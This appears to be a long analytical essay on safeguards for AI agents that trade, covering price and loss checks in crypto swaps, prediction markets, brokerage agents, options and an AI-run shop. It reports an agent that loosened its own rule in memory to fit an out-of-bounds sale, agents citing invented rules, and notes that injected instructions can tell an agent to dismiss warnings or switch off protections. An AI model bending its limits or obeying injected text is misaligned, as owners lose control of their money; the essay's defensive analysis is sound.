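In March, Aave said it was "soon deploying" Aave Shield, a feature that blocks any swap with a price impact above 25% unless the user has turned the protection off in the settings. That announcement doesn't confirm that Shield is live, so anyone who plans to rely on it should first test it with a trade it ought to block. CoW still handles swaps for Aave. EconoTimes' *Aave Pro Lets Borrowers Change the Asset Owed on V4 Loans* (2026) reported in November that CoW executes the exchange when borrowers use a new option to change which token they owe.

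Shield would have blocked the March swap, but it would have allowed a 24% loss on the same $50.4 million, about $12 million, because that is within its limit. Shield is also part of Aave's website, so it would not check orders that an agent sends straight to CoW.

The idea of refusing such a trade already existed. Rekt quotes Marc Zeller, who led a group that worked for Aave's DAO, as saying that the previous version of the website had a hard limit of roughly 30%. Aave had replaced that version in December 2025. Zeller was leaving after a bitter dispute with the company that runs the website, so he had reasons to make the comparison. The founder of DefiLlama, a data service, posted a screenshot of his own swap tool refusing the same trade. He had a product to promote, but the screenshot suggests that ordinary software could have recognised the problem at the time.

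### Should anyone be able to override the block?

After the swap, CoW argued that preventing trades takes away users' choice, which matters in a market crash or when a dollar token loses its value. Stani Kulechov, Aave's founder, also wanted to keep the system open while adding guardrails.

An override would help when a price feed is out of date. Suppose USDC falls to 60 cents and the feed still shows $1. A holder who sells 500,000 USDC for $300,000 of ETH is getting a fair price, but a 25% block would stop the sale and leave them holding a token that may fall further.

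The override is useful in that case because the reference price is wrong. For the same to be true of the March swap, the reference price would have had to be wrong by a factor of about 1,400. The user was also spending dollar tokens to buy a volatile one, so the trade was not an escape from a crash. The argument for an override is therefore much stronger at a 40% loss than at a 99.9% loss.

Critics quoted in Cross's *A $50M Lesson* wanted more than a checkbox. The design engineer James Dawson asked for much stronger friction before anyone could lose over $100,000. Luke Cannon thought that a website should never send such a trade, however many times the user confirms it. Cross lists some intermediate options, including warnings in dollars and a phrase that the user has to type. The dollar warning seems plainly better than what Aave had, because "you will pay $50,400,000 and receive about $36,000"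 is easier to understand than "99.9%", especially on a phone.

Cannon's hard stop would restrict users less than CoW's argument implies. A website that refuses an order doesn't freeze the money, and the owner can split the order, wait, or go elsewhere. A hard stop also tolerates errors in the reference price if its loss threshold is high enough. Aave's pricing error two days before the swap was 2.85%, which would have caused false refusals under a 1.5% bound but not under a 50% one. It is probably best to allow an override for moderate losses and also set a much higher limit that nobody can lift during a trade.

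### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's London trading business had the same problem when a professional was entering the trade. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority described the case in 2024 notices when they fined the business a total of £61.6 million.

On 2 May 2022 a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but an input error created one worth $444 billion, about 7,700 times as much. A pop-up listed 711 warning messages but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss all of them without scrolling down.

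Citigroup also had hard blocks, which a trader can't click away, and these stopped $255 billion of the basket. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in pieces over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges by the time the trader cancelled the order. The regulators criticised the lack of a block that would have rejected the entire basket, and found that the bank's monitoring escalated alerts too slowly.

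The warnings stopped nothing, the partial blocks stopped 57%, and execution was slow enough for the trader to notice before most of the rest went through. The March swap had no such delay and was final once it was recorded on the blockchain.

The cases need different limits, however. A value ratio would have done little to stop Citigroup's error at first, because each share sold for roughly its market price. A cap on order size would have caught the mistaken amount. The owner of the $50.4 million apparently did want to trade that amount, so a size cap high enough to allow the trade would not have prevented the loss.

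### When an agent can tick the box

Ticking a box is weak evidence that a person understood the warning, and if an agent ticks it, this shows only that the program went on to the next step. An agent that operates a website as a person would can tick the box because it can't continue its task otherwise.

Agents that call a trading service directly may not see a confirmation box at all. The documentation that Cosmos, a network of linked blockchains, publishes for one swap service describes warnings for trades that lose more than 10% of their dollar value and for routes whose safety the service can't determine. It recommends that developers set an option called "allow_unsafe" to false. That is sound advice, but the override is a single word in the request, so an agent that writes the request controls it.

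Warnings may still help as information. In the Proof-Gated Signing test, simulation results helped the language-model reviewer catch fake pools, though not other kinds of theft. A model that reads "receive about $36,000" may well stop where a hurried person didn't. But an attacker who can insert text into an agent's instructions can tell it that such warnings are routine.

Most of the remedies proposed after March are designed for a human at the screen. An agent can type a confirmation phrase as easily as it can tick a box, and if it controls the owner's browser, it can open the settings and switch off Shield. A cooling-off period is better, but only if the service notifies a person who can cancel the order. Cross draws a parallel with agents that ran up $47,000 in software charges while stuck in a loop. That system also had a safeguard, but the developers hadn't set it for a failure of that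 size.

For an agent's wallet, the override therefore has to use something the agent doesn't have, such as a key on the owner's own phone. The approval request should give the dollar value of both sides of the trade at an independent price, and the approval should cover only that order and expire within minutes. Requests also have to be rare, because an owner who receives one for every swap will soon approve them the way Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings. With the two bounds suggested earlier, the wallet would send a request only for losses above 10%. Above a much higher limit, say 50%, the wallet should refuse the trade without offering an override. The owner could change that limit, but the change would take effect a day later, so that neither a persuasive agent nor an impatient owner could remove it for the current trade.

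## What happened when agents traded with real money

The test of Proof-Gated Signing used only attacks its developer had thought of. Live trading also exposes mistakes that agents make when nobody is attacking them. In 2026, three projects published records of language models trading for weeks at live prices. DX Terminal Pro and Prediction Arena used real money. AllPath used simulated money in a brokerage's practice account, but its records show in more detail who caught which mistake.

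### DX Terminal Pro

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day tournament in which 3,505 agents traded their users' ETH for 12 joke tokens on the Base blockchain. The agents carried out roughly 300,000 on-chain actions and traded about $20 million. Barton, Constantakis and their colleagues belong to DX Research Group, which ran the tournament.

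Each user put ETH into a vault, a contract holding that user's money, and set five sliders for things such as how often to trade and how much to spend. Users could also write instructions in ordinary language. They couldn't pick individual trades, but they could pause the agent or order an emergency sale. Every agent ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B. Twelve to fifteen times an hour, software assembled a prompt from the user's settings, market data and the agent's recent decisions, and the model chose to buy, sell or do nothing.

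Each swap cost 2.3% in fees, so an agent that bought a token and sold it back at the same price lost 4.5%. On $20 million of trading, the fees come to about $460,000.

### Limits in the prompt and limits in the software

Some of the controls were only text for the model to read, while others applied whatever the model did.

| Control | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Five sliders and the user's written strategy | Prompt |
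| Waiting times before trading the same token again | Prompt |
| Largest trade, from 5% to 100% of the available ETH | Software refused larger trades |
| Slippage tolerance, from 0.1% to 50% | Software enforced the user's setting |
| Approved tokens, sufficient balance, minimum output | Software refused trades that failed |
| Powers of the account that traded for the agent | Contract allowed swaps but no withdrawals or changes to settings |

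The trade-size slider shows the difference between guidance and an enforced limit. Agents spent about 2% of their available ETH on a trade at the lowest setting and about 95% at the highest. The setting was guidance, which most agents followed. If the user had also capped trades at 50%, the software would have refused a 95% trade whatever the agent's reasons.

The slippage tolerance and minimum output come closest to a price check. Barton and colleagues don't say which price was used to calculate the minimum. If it was the pool's own quote, these limits had the weakness described in the first section, and a user who chose the 50% tolerance would have accepted as few as half the quoted tokens.

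The prompt also gave each agent a maximum price impact and the largest purchase of each token that would stay within it. These figures could help an agent avoid losses from price impact, which a minimum based on a quote doesn't prevent. But price impact isn't among the enforced limits listed in the paper, so it is unclear whether the software would have stopped an agent that ignored them. An independent reference price would have been hard to find because the tokens were created for the tournament, and its own pools were probably their only real market.

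### The 99.9% settlement figure

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of valid transactions settled. They count a transaction as valid only if the software could parse the model's answer, the proposed trade passed every check, and the system submitted it. If agents proposed 100 trades, the checks rejected 40, and the other 60 settled, the settlement rate would be 100%. They say they counted rejected answers separately, but they don't publish the number, so readers can't tell how often the checks were needed.

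The figure also does not measure value. The $50 million swap of March 2026 counts as a success by this measure because it was valid, someone submitted it, and it settled.

The paper's second 99.9% figure comes from an internal test of whether models could construct a correct swap on Ethereum. Claude 4 scored 87% in May 2025 and Claude 4.6 scored 96% in March 2026, which rose to 99.9% with the tournament's prompts and checks. This is a real gain in reliability, but it again applies to building trades, not to judging their price.

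### Invented rules and misread fees

Before the launch, the team revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. They compared versions by replaying 3,000 saved situations with the market, portfolio and settings unchanged. They also had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning. The failures below come from these tests.

In 57% of decisions to sell, the agent cited a rule in its reasoning that didn't exist, such as "Rule A". The share fell to 3% after the developers removed wording that sounded like law, told the model that its earlier decisions weren't precedents, and banned invented rules and thresholds. A value check would have missed this problem, because a sale at the market price passes whatever the reason for it. If the agent later buys the token back, it has lost 4.5% for nothing, and only a loss budget would eventually stop the agent.

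The agents' attention to fees depended on where the prompt mentioned them. When the sentence about the 2.3% fee was in the eighth paragraph, 3% of the reasoning samples cited it. After the developers moved it to the first paragraph, 74% did. Many agents then became reluctant to trade, and fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions to do nothing. The developers put the fee next to a note that these tokens typically move 10% to 50% in a day, which brought that share below 10%.

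It isn't clear that this improved the agents' judgement. An agent pays the fee whether a token rises or falls 30%, so one that can't predict the direction loses 4.5% on the average round trip, however volatile the token is. Barton and colleagues say they wanted agents to consider fees enough to avoid reflexive trading without becoming paralysed, which is a sensible aim. But they measured only how often agents traded and mentioned fees, which doesn't show that the extra trades were worth making.

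Agents also treated numerical limits in the prompt as targets. The developers suggested minimum shares of turns on which an agent should do nothing. Agents on the most active setting then traded on 8.3% of turns, less often than agents on the middle setting, which traded on 10.7%. Agents took "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold exactly a third, and some traded repeatedly to get back to it. An agent told to "never lose more than 3%" might likewise treat a 3% loss as normal.

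The replays are better evidence than most in this field because they changed the prompt while holding the market fixed. The labels are weaker evidence because a second model assigned them based on what the first one wrote, and an agent that stops mentioning "Rule A" may still be selling for no good reason.

### A token worth more than its price

The tournament periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value. It used the money in that token's pool to buy the leading token, and holders of the eliminated token received compensation from a reserve. When the tournament eliminated a token called DOGPANTS in testing, its price crashed and the agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding could have paid more than selling.

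The prompt had described the crash before the payout. The developers rewrote it to explain the payout first, without telling the agents what to do. The affected agents later had 78.0% of their money invested, up from 42.9%. This large change in behaviour is only indirect evidence that the agents now valued the token correctly.

A check against the market price wouldn't have helped here. Suppose a token trades at 40 cents and its holders are about to receive 60 cents per token. An agent that sells at 40 cents gets the market price, so the value ratio is 1 and the trade passes, but the owner has given up a third of the token's value. To catch this, the reference value has to include the payout, so somebody has to read the rules and write them into the check.

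### Agents that all buy at once

The developers froze the prompt and the checks for the tournament. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase made FEET look more popular to the next agent. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes.

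A limit on each trade does little about this. Suppose a constant-product pool holds 100 ETH and 1,544 agents each spend 0.05 ETH on its token. Ignoring fees, each purchase gets a price within 0.1% of the pool's price just before it, so it passes almost any limit measured from that price. Together the agents spend 77.2 ETH and multiply the price by 1.772², or about 3.1, so the last agent pays about three times as much per token as the first.

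A time-weighted average price would help here even though it comes from the same pool. If the purchases are spread evenly over the hour, the last one's price is about 27% above the pool's 30-minute average, so a 10% limit would block it. The same limit would also block purchases when good news pushes the price up, so it suits an owner who doesn't mind missing a rally.

Barton and colleagues don't give the total profit or loss, but most owners in every active group failed to make a profit. The highest success rate was 41%, among the 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy text but never the chat. Users who gave specific exit conditions profited 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform, but they may also have been better traders, and Barton and colleagues don't claim that the instructions caused the difference.

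### Prediction Arena

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on six language models that traded on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events such as elections and the weather. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Each model started with $10,000 of real money and traded from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Five of the six also traded on Polymarket, a similar exchange, for the last four weeks.

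The project had three main financial safeguards:

- A model could put at most 15% of its account's value into one market, measured by what it paid.
- The software checked that the account could afford each trade, including fees.
- Each account was separate, with no borrowing and no transfers between accounts.

All six models lost money on Kalshi, with losses between 16.0% and 30.8%. The safeguards kept each model from losing more than its $10,000 or putting everything on one bet, but they didn't test whether a price was reasonable. For example, a model could spend $1,500 on 2,500 contracts at 60 cents each when the event has a 30% chance of happening. Those contracts would be worth $750 on average, yet the trade would pass all three safeguards. The position limit is 15% of the account, so it shrinks as the account does, and losing the maximum ten times in a row would leave 0.85^10, or 19.7%,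 of the money.

A value check would catch only some of these losses. Suppose the best offer to sell a contract is 50 cents and the best offer to buy it is 20 cents. A model that pays 50 cents could immediately resell for only 20. The midpoint is 35 cents, so the value ratio is 0.7, and a 10% bound would stop the purchase. Prediction Arena already had the data for this check because it valued every position at the price somebody would pay for it. It would have recorded a 60% loss as soon as the purchase went through, and the software could have calculated this beforehand.

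But a check against the market price can't fix bad predictions. If the market price is 60 cents and the model pays 60 cents, the trade passes even if the model's forecast is badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of a model's first bet on a market was closely tied to how well it did overall. They also point out that a tight position limit would penalize a model that correctly gave a 90% chance to an event priced at 60 cents, and they describe a 15% limit as a compromise.

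On Polymarket, the same models lost only 1.1% on average. They chose their own markets there instead of working from a fixed list, which may have helped. They also made far fewer trades, 481 compared with 2,916 over a longer period on Kalshi, and the average includes one model that made no trades. This evidence doesn't justify attributing much of the difference to either exchange's design.

### AllPath's three kinds of check

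*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that trades US shares and options and proposes changes to its own trading rules every night. It ran on a practice account from August 2026, alongside a second account that copied Zhang's real holdings but couldn't send orders. Zhang was also the operator, and approved or rejected the agent's proposals.

| Who checks | What they check | What they can miss |
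|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Order value, trades per day, money in options, and whether a rule change is based on the current version | A correctly written order or rule that is a bad idea |
| The agent's nightly review | The day's trades and the agent's own rules, with at most 12 rounds of tool use by default and no power to trade | Mistakes that come from the model's own beliefs |
| The operator | Whether a trade or rule makes sense | Anything the screen hides or labels wrongly |

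The code never compares an order's price with an outside value, but for orders that need approval, the operator sees that comparison on the screen. In one example from the demonstration data, a rule says to buy $2,000 of the chipmaker AMD if the price falls below $155. The rule fires at $154.62, but by the time the operator looks, the price is $164.15 and the screen shows a rise of 6.2%, so a careful operator would decline. Orders from rules marked as fully automatic go through without anyone seeing that figure.

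Slow approval also led to trades that the rules didn't allow. One rule was to sell Micron shares above $1,050, but they sold at $1,038. The agent noted in its memory that approvals took 20 minutes to two hours, and told itself to accept results within about 1% of such prices. The sale was 1.1% too low, slightly outside even that range. A limit order at $1,050 would have enforced the rule. Instead, the agent loosened its standard to fit the result, and the only check on its memory entries is for injected instructions.

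The nightly review caught an important error. One strategy limited a holding to less than 12, meaning 12%, but the software measured holdings as fractions of the portfolio, so the limit could never apply. The code had accepted the rule because its syntax was valid. The agent proposed limits of 0.16 and 0.2, and the operator approved them.

### With and without human approval

For two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve every rule change from the nightly review. For the next five weeks, changes that passed the code checks took effect automatically.

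| | Human approval | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 11–27 August | 27 August–2 October |
| Changes proposed | 6 | 56 |
| Changes applied | 4 | 56 |
| Rejected by code | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected by the operator | 2 | Not applicable |
| Usual time to apply or decide | 8.8 hours (median) | About two minutes or less |

Both rejected changes would have meant buying chip shares near the market price after the shares had risen. The operator thought the rise was part of a cycle and preferred to wait. Zhang doesn't report the account's returns, so readers can't tell whether the operator or the agent was right.

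During the automatic period, the agent added 19 rules, and the operator removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. Zhang interprets this as delayed human review. A week's delay is tolerable with practice money, but a bad rule could make many trades with real money in that time. Zhang also notes that a removal doesn't prove the rule was wrong, since the operator may have been reorganising the strategy.

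The code rejected nothing, which may mean that the agent never proposed anything the code should have stopped, or that the code checked for the wrong things. An emergency rule that would have restored human approval after a large loss was never triggered.

### When the check isn't running

Zhang lists 20 defects and incidents, six of which appeared in live operation. In the most worrying one, all four live strategies stayed marked as drafts for days, so the software never monitored their stop-losses (rules to sell if the price falls too far), yet every screen showed the strategies as normal. Zhang added a permanent "not monitored" label and a line showing when the software last checked the market. A price check can also fail to run, and its owner may not notice because trades still go through.

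In another incident, the price feed returned a previous closing price that wasn't a finite number, and the code caught it. This kind of error is dangerous for value checks because, in most programming languages, any greater-than or less-than comparison with "not a number" is false. A check that refuses a trade if the loss is greater than 3% will therefore allow the trade when the loss can't be calculated. If the software instead accepts a trade only when the loss is at most 3%, the same error blocks the trade.

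The broker's software once reported that requests had succeeded but returned no order numbers. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and used up five one-time rules on trades that never happened. The operator found the problem by reading the journal.

### The comparison nobody ran

In all three projects, the system's builders reported their own results, and none ran a live group of agents without the enforced price or size limits. DX Terminal Pro's replays compared prompts, and Prediction Arena gave every model the same limits. AllPath switched off human approval, but only for rule changes, with one operator and in a different market from the weeks before.

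Only 12 share orders went through AllPath's approval queue, so even if none had been at a bad price, the true rate of bad prices could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. DX Terminal Pro's 300,000 actions are a far larger sample, but they aren't independent when a thousand agents buy the same token in an hour. Three to eight weeks of trading may also include no market panic, which is when US share-price bands were triggered most often.

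Few people would volunteer their money for a test group with no protection. A safer test is to let the trades go ahead and record which ones a check would have refused, as the US exchanges did when they studied narrower price bands. Someone could do this for DX Terminal Pro because its transactions are public. For each swap, they would compare the price the agent got with the pool's average price before the swap, and look at the price ten minutes later. That would give a first estimate of how often a given bound would stop bad trades and how often it would block good ones.

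### What retail brokers offer

Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July 2026, according to The Information. The brokers' products differ in how much freedom they give the AI. FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios* describes agents that carry out a customer's instructions when set conditions are met. In June, after buying the company Composer, SoFi (2026) announced a product that uses AI to help write a strategy. Fixed rules then do the trading, according to PYMNTS's *SoFi Ventures Into AI Investing With Composer Acquisition*. At Robinhood, the customer's own agent can decide what to buy.

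The table combines the companies' own pages with the comparison of their disclosures in Boston 25 News.

| Product | Controls | Terms on losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Separate account, notifications, order previews, button to disconnect the agent | Customer assumes all risk |
| Public | Customer approves each agent before it starts and can pause or change it | Customer must monitor the agent and act at once to limit losses |
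| SoFi's Composer | Rules set in advance, which the customer can test on past data | Customer makes the final decision, and departs from the strategy at their own risk |
| Coinbase for Agents | Separate account, limits on money, assets and trade size | Customer takes full responsibility |
| Webull | Agent connects to the main account, with no separate one described | Customer must verify orders, and Webull accepts no liability |

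A separate account matters most when all other safeguards fail, because it limits the loss to what the customer put in. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says an agent can read all of a customer's accounts but can trade in only one. Coinbase's limits on trade size are closer to Prediction Arena's safeguards.

The terms give customers little recourse. Public warns that nobody can cancel or reverse a completed trade. Robinhood (2026) says its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve disputes, but the customer still bears the risk. The US scheme that protects brokerage customers covers assets that go missing when a broker fails. Boston 25 News points out that it doesn't cover a customer's bad trade at a solvent broker. Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of the US House of Representatives, wrote in June that these products raise serious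 questions about brokers' responsibilities and the accountability of AI developers.

### Which of them document a price check

The comparison in Boston 25 News lists no price check for any of the five products, but they may still have one. The comparison covers who bears the risk and the main safeguards, and brokers often describe order handling elsewhere.

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists a tool that simulates a share order and returns "pre-trade warnings". It doesn't say what triggers a warning or whether an agent has to run the simulation before placing the order with a separate tool. The customer can also tell the agent to trade without asking. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, which promotes agents that customers create in its app, says that approvals are on by default.

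The other feature limits the price at which an order can be filled. Robinhood's *Limit order* explains that, in some cases, the order form creates a limit order set 2% from the last trade on a Nasdaq exchange. If the last trade was at $20, a buyer pays at most $20.40 and a seller gets at least $19.60. The customer can change the limit, and the last trade can be a poor reference for a share that rarely trades. It's unclear from the page, which covers the general order form, whether the same setting applies to orders from agents.

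During normal trading hours, the form usually creates a market order instead, which accepts the next available price. Robinhood's *Market order* warns that this price isn't guaranteed. The exchanges' price bands still give some protection, but they are much looser. For a smaller company's share with a reference price of $20, the band allows trades up to $22, so an agent buying 500 shares could overpay by $1,000, compared with $200 under the 2% limit.

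An owner can tell an agent to use only limit orders, but DX Terminal Pro showed that a model may interpret instructions in its prompt loosely. Robinhood already has the price data and the formula, so it could instead apply its 2% limit to every order from an agent's account and let only the customer change that limit.

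## Trades and purchases without a reliable market price

Robinhood's 2% limit relies on a recent trade at a sensible price. An obscure token, a share in a pooled investment, an option or a used laptop may not have one. The check then has to estimate value another way, and for options it also has to limit how much the agent could owe.

### Tokens that sell for less than their quoted value

Suppose a stranger offers an agent a million units of a token for 98,000 USDC. The last trade was at 10 cents, which makes the tokens worth $100,000 on paper. But the only market is a constant-product pool with 100,000 tokens and 10,000 USDC. If the agent sold its million there, it would receive

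10,000 × 1,000,000 / (100,000 + 1,000,000) = 9,091 USDC.

The value ratio is 1.02 at the last price but 0.09 at the sale price. Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold for less than a tenth of their paper value for the same reason. A check should therefore value a thinly traded token at what a simulated sale of the whole amount would return, and reject the trade if there is no market to simulate. Proof-Gated Signing is stricter and rejects every token it doesn't track.

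The simulation has to use the pool as it was before the agent's purchase. If the agent spends 5,000 USDC in this pool, it gets 33,333 tokens. Selling them back right away returns the full 5,000 USDC, ignoring fees, because the agent's own money is still in the pool. A purchase of any size would therefore pass the test. In the pool's original state, the same tokens would sell for 2,500 USDC, a ratio of 0.5. With a 3% bound, the agent could spend only about $155 there. That limit may be too strict for an owner who plans to sell slowly, but the price may fall before they finish selling.

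When the agent is selling a token, the software can apply the stricter rule for conflicting price sources, which uses the highest estimate for what leaves the wallet and the lowest for what arrives. Simulated sale proceeds are the wrong measure here, because the check would compare the sale with a simulation of the same sale, and the two would always match. The stricter rule will block some legitimate sales of thinly traded tokens, which the owner can then approve or split into smaller ones.

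An attacker can also make a market look deeper than it is. Before making the offer, the stranger could add 990,000 USDC and 9.9 million tokens to the pool. The simulated sale would then return 90,909 USDC, and the trade would pass a 10% bound. The stranger could withdraw the money after the agent pays, and would risk little unless somebody else traded in between. Using the smallest reserves that the pool held over the past week would stop an attacker who can't leave the money there that long.

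### Shares in vaults and pools

A vault holds tokens for several depositors and gives them shares. Even if nobody trades the shares, software can value them from the contents:

share value = (value of tokens held − debts) / number of shares.

A vault that has issued 1,000 shares and holds 200 ETH and 500,000 USDC has $1,000,000 in assets when ETH costs $2,500. If it also owes 200,000 USDC, each share is worth $800, but an agent that overlooks the debt might pay $1,000 for one.

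The prices can come from oracle feeds, but an attacker may be able to change the pool's contents. The pool in the first section holds 1,000 ETH and 2,500,000 USDC, worth $5 million. If an attacker pays in another 2,500,000 USDC and takes out 500 ETH, the contents are worth $6.25 million at outside prices. An agent that buys a share of the pool at that moment overpays by 25%. The attacker then trades back, losing only fees.

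For a constant-product pool, the check can calculate what the reserves would be once arbitrageurs had brought the pool back to the outside price. With reserves of x ETH and y USDC, and an outside price of p dollars per ETH, the value of the pool is

2 × √(x × y × p).

The attacker's trade leaves x × y unchanged, so the formula gives $5 million both before and after it.

Valuing the vault's contents also catches an attack that exploits rounding in new vaults. The attacker makes a tiny deposit, receives one share unit, and then sends the vault 10,000 USDC without taking more shares. The next depositor pays in 19,999 USDC, which should buy 1.9999 units, but the contract rounds this down to one. The vault now holds about 30,000 USDC and has two units outstanding, so the depositor's unit is worth about 15,000 USDC. A check that simulates the deposit and values the result rejects the deposit because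 the depositor would receive only 0.75 of the value they paid in.

A vault share may be worth less than the assets behind it if the owner can't withdraw them. A vault that has lent out 90% of its USDC can pay only the first depositors who ask. The check should simulate withdrawing the full amount and value the shares at the lower of what the withdrawal returns and what the underlying assets are worth.

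### A fair premium doesn't make an option safe

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, until an expiry date. A put gives the right to sell. The buyer pays the seller a price called the premium. A standard US contract covers 100 shares.

Suppose an agent sells a call option on 100 shares with a strike price of $110 when the shares trade at $100. It receives $200, which is exactly what the option is worth, so the value ratio is 1. If the share price then rises to $150, the agent must deliver shares worth $15,000 for $11,000, and loses $3,800 after the premium. At $300, it loses $18,800. The potential loss has no upper limit unless the agent owns the shares or has bought another call to cover the loss.

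Human traders make this mistake too. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a fund that sold uncovered options on natural gas. After the price jumped 18% in 2018, the fund told about 290 clients that their money was gone and they might owe its broker more.

Options therefore need a worst-case-loss check, which calculates the most that a position could lose at expiry. For options on the same share with the same expiry date, the profit or loss at expiry changes in a straight line between strikes, so the software only has to test a share price of zero and each strike, then work out whether losses keep growing above the highest strike. They do if the agent has sold more calls than it can cover with shares and calls it owns.

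In Wang and Saxena's example, an agent sells a put with a $100 strike and buys one with a $95 strike for protection. It collects $100 overall.

| Share price at expiry | Put sold | Put bought | Premium | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$10,000 | +$9,500 | +$100 | −$400 |
| $95 | −$500 | $0 | +$100 | −$400 |
| $100 | $0 | $0 | +$100 | +$100 |

This position can lose at most $400. Wang and Saxena give $9,900 as the maximum loss without the second put. The true figure would be slightly lower, because the agent would not have paid for that put.

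An attacker can persuade an agent to drop the second put without lying, since such puts may well expire worthless in most months. The agent is still betting that the share won't fall. Both puts may be fairly priced, in which case a value check would find nothing wrong. A $1,000 limit on the worst-case loss would allow the pair but block the single put.

The value check is still necessary because a limit on the worst-case loss can miss an overpayment. An agent that pays $500 for an option worth $200 can lose at most $500, so the trade may pass the limit. Software can estimate an option's value using implied volatility, which is the size of the price moves that would justify current option quotes. It should calculate that number from the quotes rather than take it from a news article.

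Something bought at a fair price can still lose value quickly. Wang and Saxena give the example of a 30-day call bought at an implied volatility of 80% just before a scheduled announcement, with its strike at the current share price. If implied volatility drops to 25% afterwards, the buyer loses money unless the share has risen by more than 8.7%. By the Black–Scholes formula, the call on a $100 share falls from about $9.13 to $2.86 if the share price doesn't change.

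### What 26 options agents check

Wang and Saxena published their survey in October 2026. They screened 765 GitHub repositories and searched brokers' documentation and the research literature. They then scored 26 systems: all eight broker interfaces they found, two academic systems, the seven eligible open-source projects with at least 20 stars, and nine smaller projects chosen for variety.

The assessment checked for 18 safeguards, including worst-case-loss limits, checks on market data, trading limits and emergency stops. A safeguard earned full marks only if something outside the language model enforced it. An instruction in the prompt, or a check the agent could clear by itself, earned partial marks.

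| Finding | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can place orders | 22 of 26 |
| Can execute without a mandatory human step on each order | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach an unbounded loss | 13 of 26 |
| Both of the above | 10 of 26 |
| Enforce a limit or human approval on every order | 10 of 22 |
| Calculate and enforce a maximum loss before trading | 4 of 22 |
| Compare market data with an independent source | 0 of 26 |

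The count of 13 reflects what the documented settings allow, not what usually happens. Wang and Saxena assumed the most permissive configuration and the highest level of options trading that each broker offers. Many customers' accounts would therefore block the worst trades. They read code and documents but didn't attack running agents, and one person did the scoring with help from language models. They found no public report of a loss by an autonomous options agent.

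Some brokers' safeguards still have gaps. Webull's server contains limits on order value and quantity, but the code that checks option orders never applies them. The broker tastytrade requires a trial run before each order, but the agent that requests the trial can also confirm it. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation require the customer to approve every order. However, a customer who sees an offer to collect a premium may not notice that the protective option is missing, so the approval screen needs to show the worst-case loss.

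Wang and Saxena report that four of the 13 systems cap order size. That count is doubtful because their category includes mandatory human approval, which seems to be how Interactive Brokers and TradeStation qualified. A cap on order size also doesn't limit the loss on an uncovered call.

Robinhood and Alpaca forbid uncovered options, which rules out unbounded losses. But both allow an agent to sell a put if the account has enough cash set aside to buy the shares. The owner could still lose about $9,900 on the single put in the example, and would need a separate check to set a lower limit.

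Wang and Saxena want brokers to calculate the worst-case loss for the whole order and for each option in it, and to reject any order where either loss is unbounded or above the account's cap. They worry that one option may trade before the other. Taken literally, though, their rule would ban ordinary call spreads, because the sold call has an unbounded loss on its own. It would be better to send both options as a single order that can't fill one without the other, as one of the surveyed projects already does. The check also has to cover the whole account, because an agent that sells its protective put a week later has the same exposure as if only the other option had traded.

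### A shop run by an AI

Ordinary goods often have no single market price, but a seller at least knows what it paid. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic reports that during the first phase, the agent quoted prices for metal cubes without research, and its worst loss came from buying many cubes and then offering them for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into discounts and free items.

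A cost floor, which rejects any sale below the purchase price, would have stopped those sales. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. A cost floor wouldn't have helped there, because this kind of check applies only to trades the agent proposes.

In the second phase of Anthropic's experiment, the agent had instructions to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its inventory system also showed what it had paid for each item. Quoted prices tended to rise, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required procedure among its most useful changes. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the procedure's effect from those of other changes, since Anthropic also switched to newer models and better tools, and its staff grew tired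 of asking for discounts.

Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. The two agents used the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, so the manager wasn't much of an independent check. A limit on giveaways would have to count discounts, refunds and credits together, or the losses could move from one to another.

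Price research didn't stop the manager from proposing one risky deal. An engineer asked to lock in a price for onions in January, and the manager found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound. It proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the shop would pay the difference if the price rose. The price was reasonable, but the contract didn't cap what the shop could owe. At $2 a pound, it would have owed $540. A colleague stopped the deal because US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

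### Agents that buy

Buying agents can make the opposite mistake and pay too much. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and property. Each buyer knew the retail price and had a budget between 80% of the estimated wholesale cost and 120% of the retail price.

When given the largest budgets, four of the nine models sometimes paid more than the retail price. Often the buyer had revealed its budget when the seller asked, and the seller had then quoted a price close to it. A spending cap doesn't prevent this, because a $1,200 budget allows a $200 overpayment on a product that retails for $1,000. A few lines of code that reject any price above retail would prevent these overpayments.

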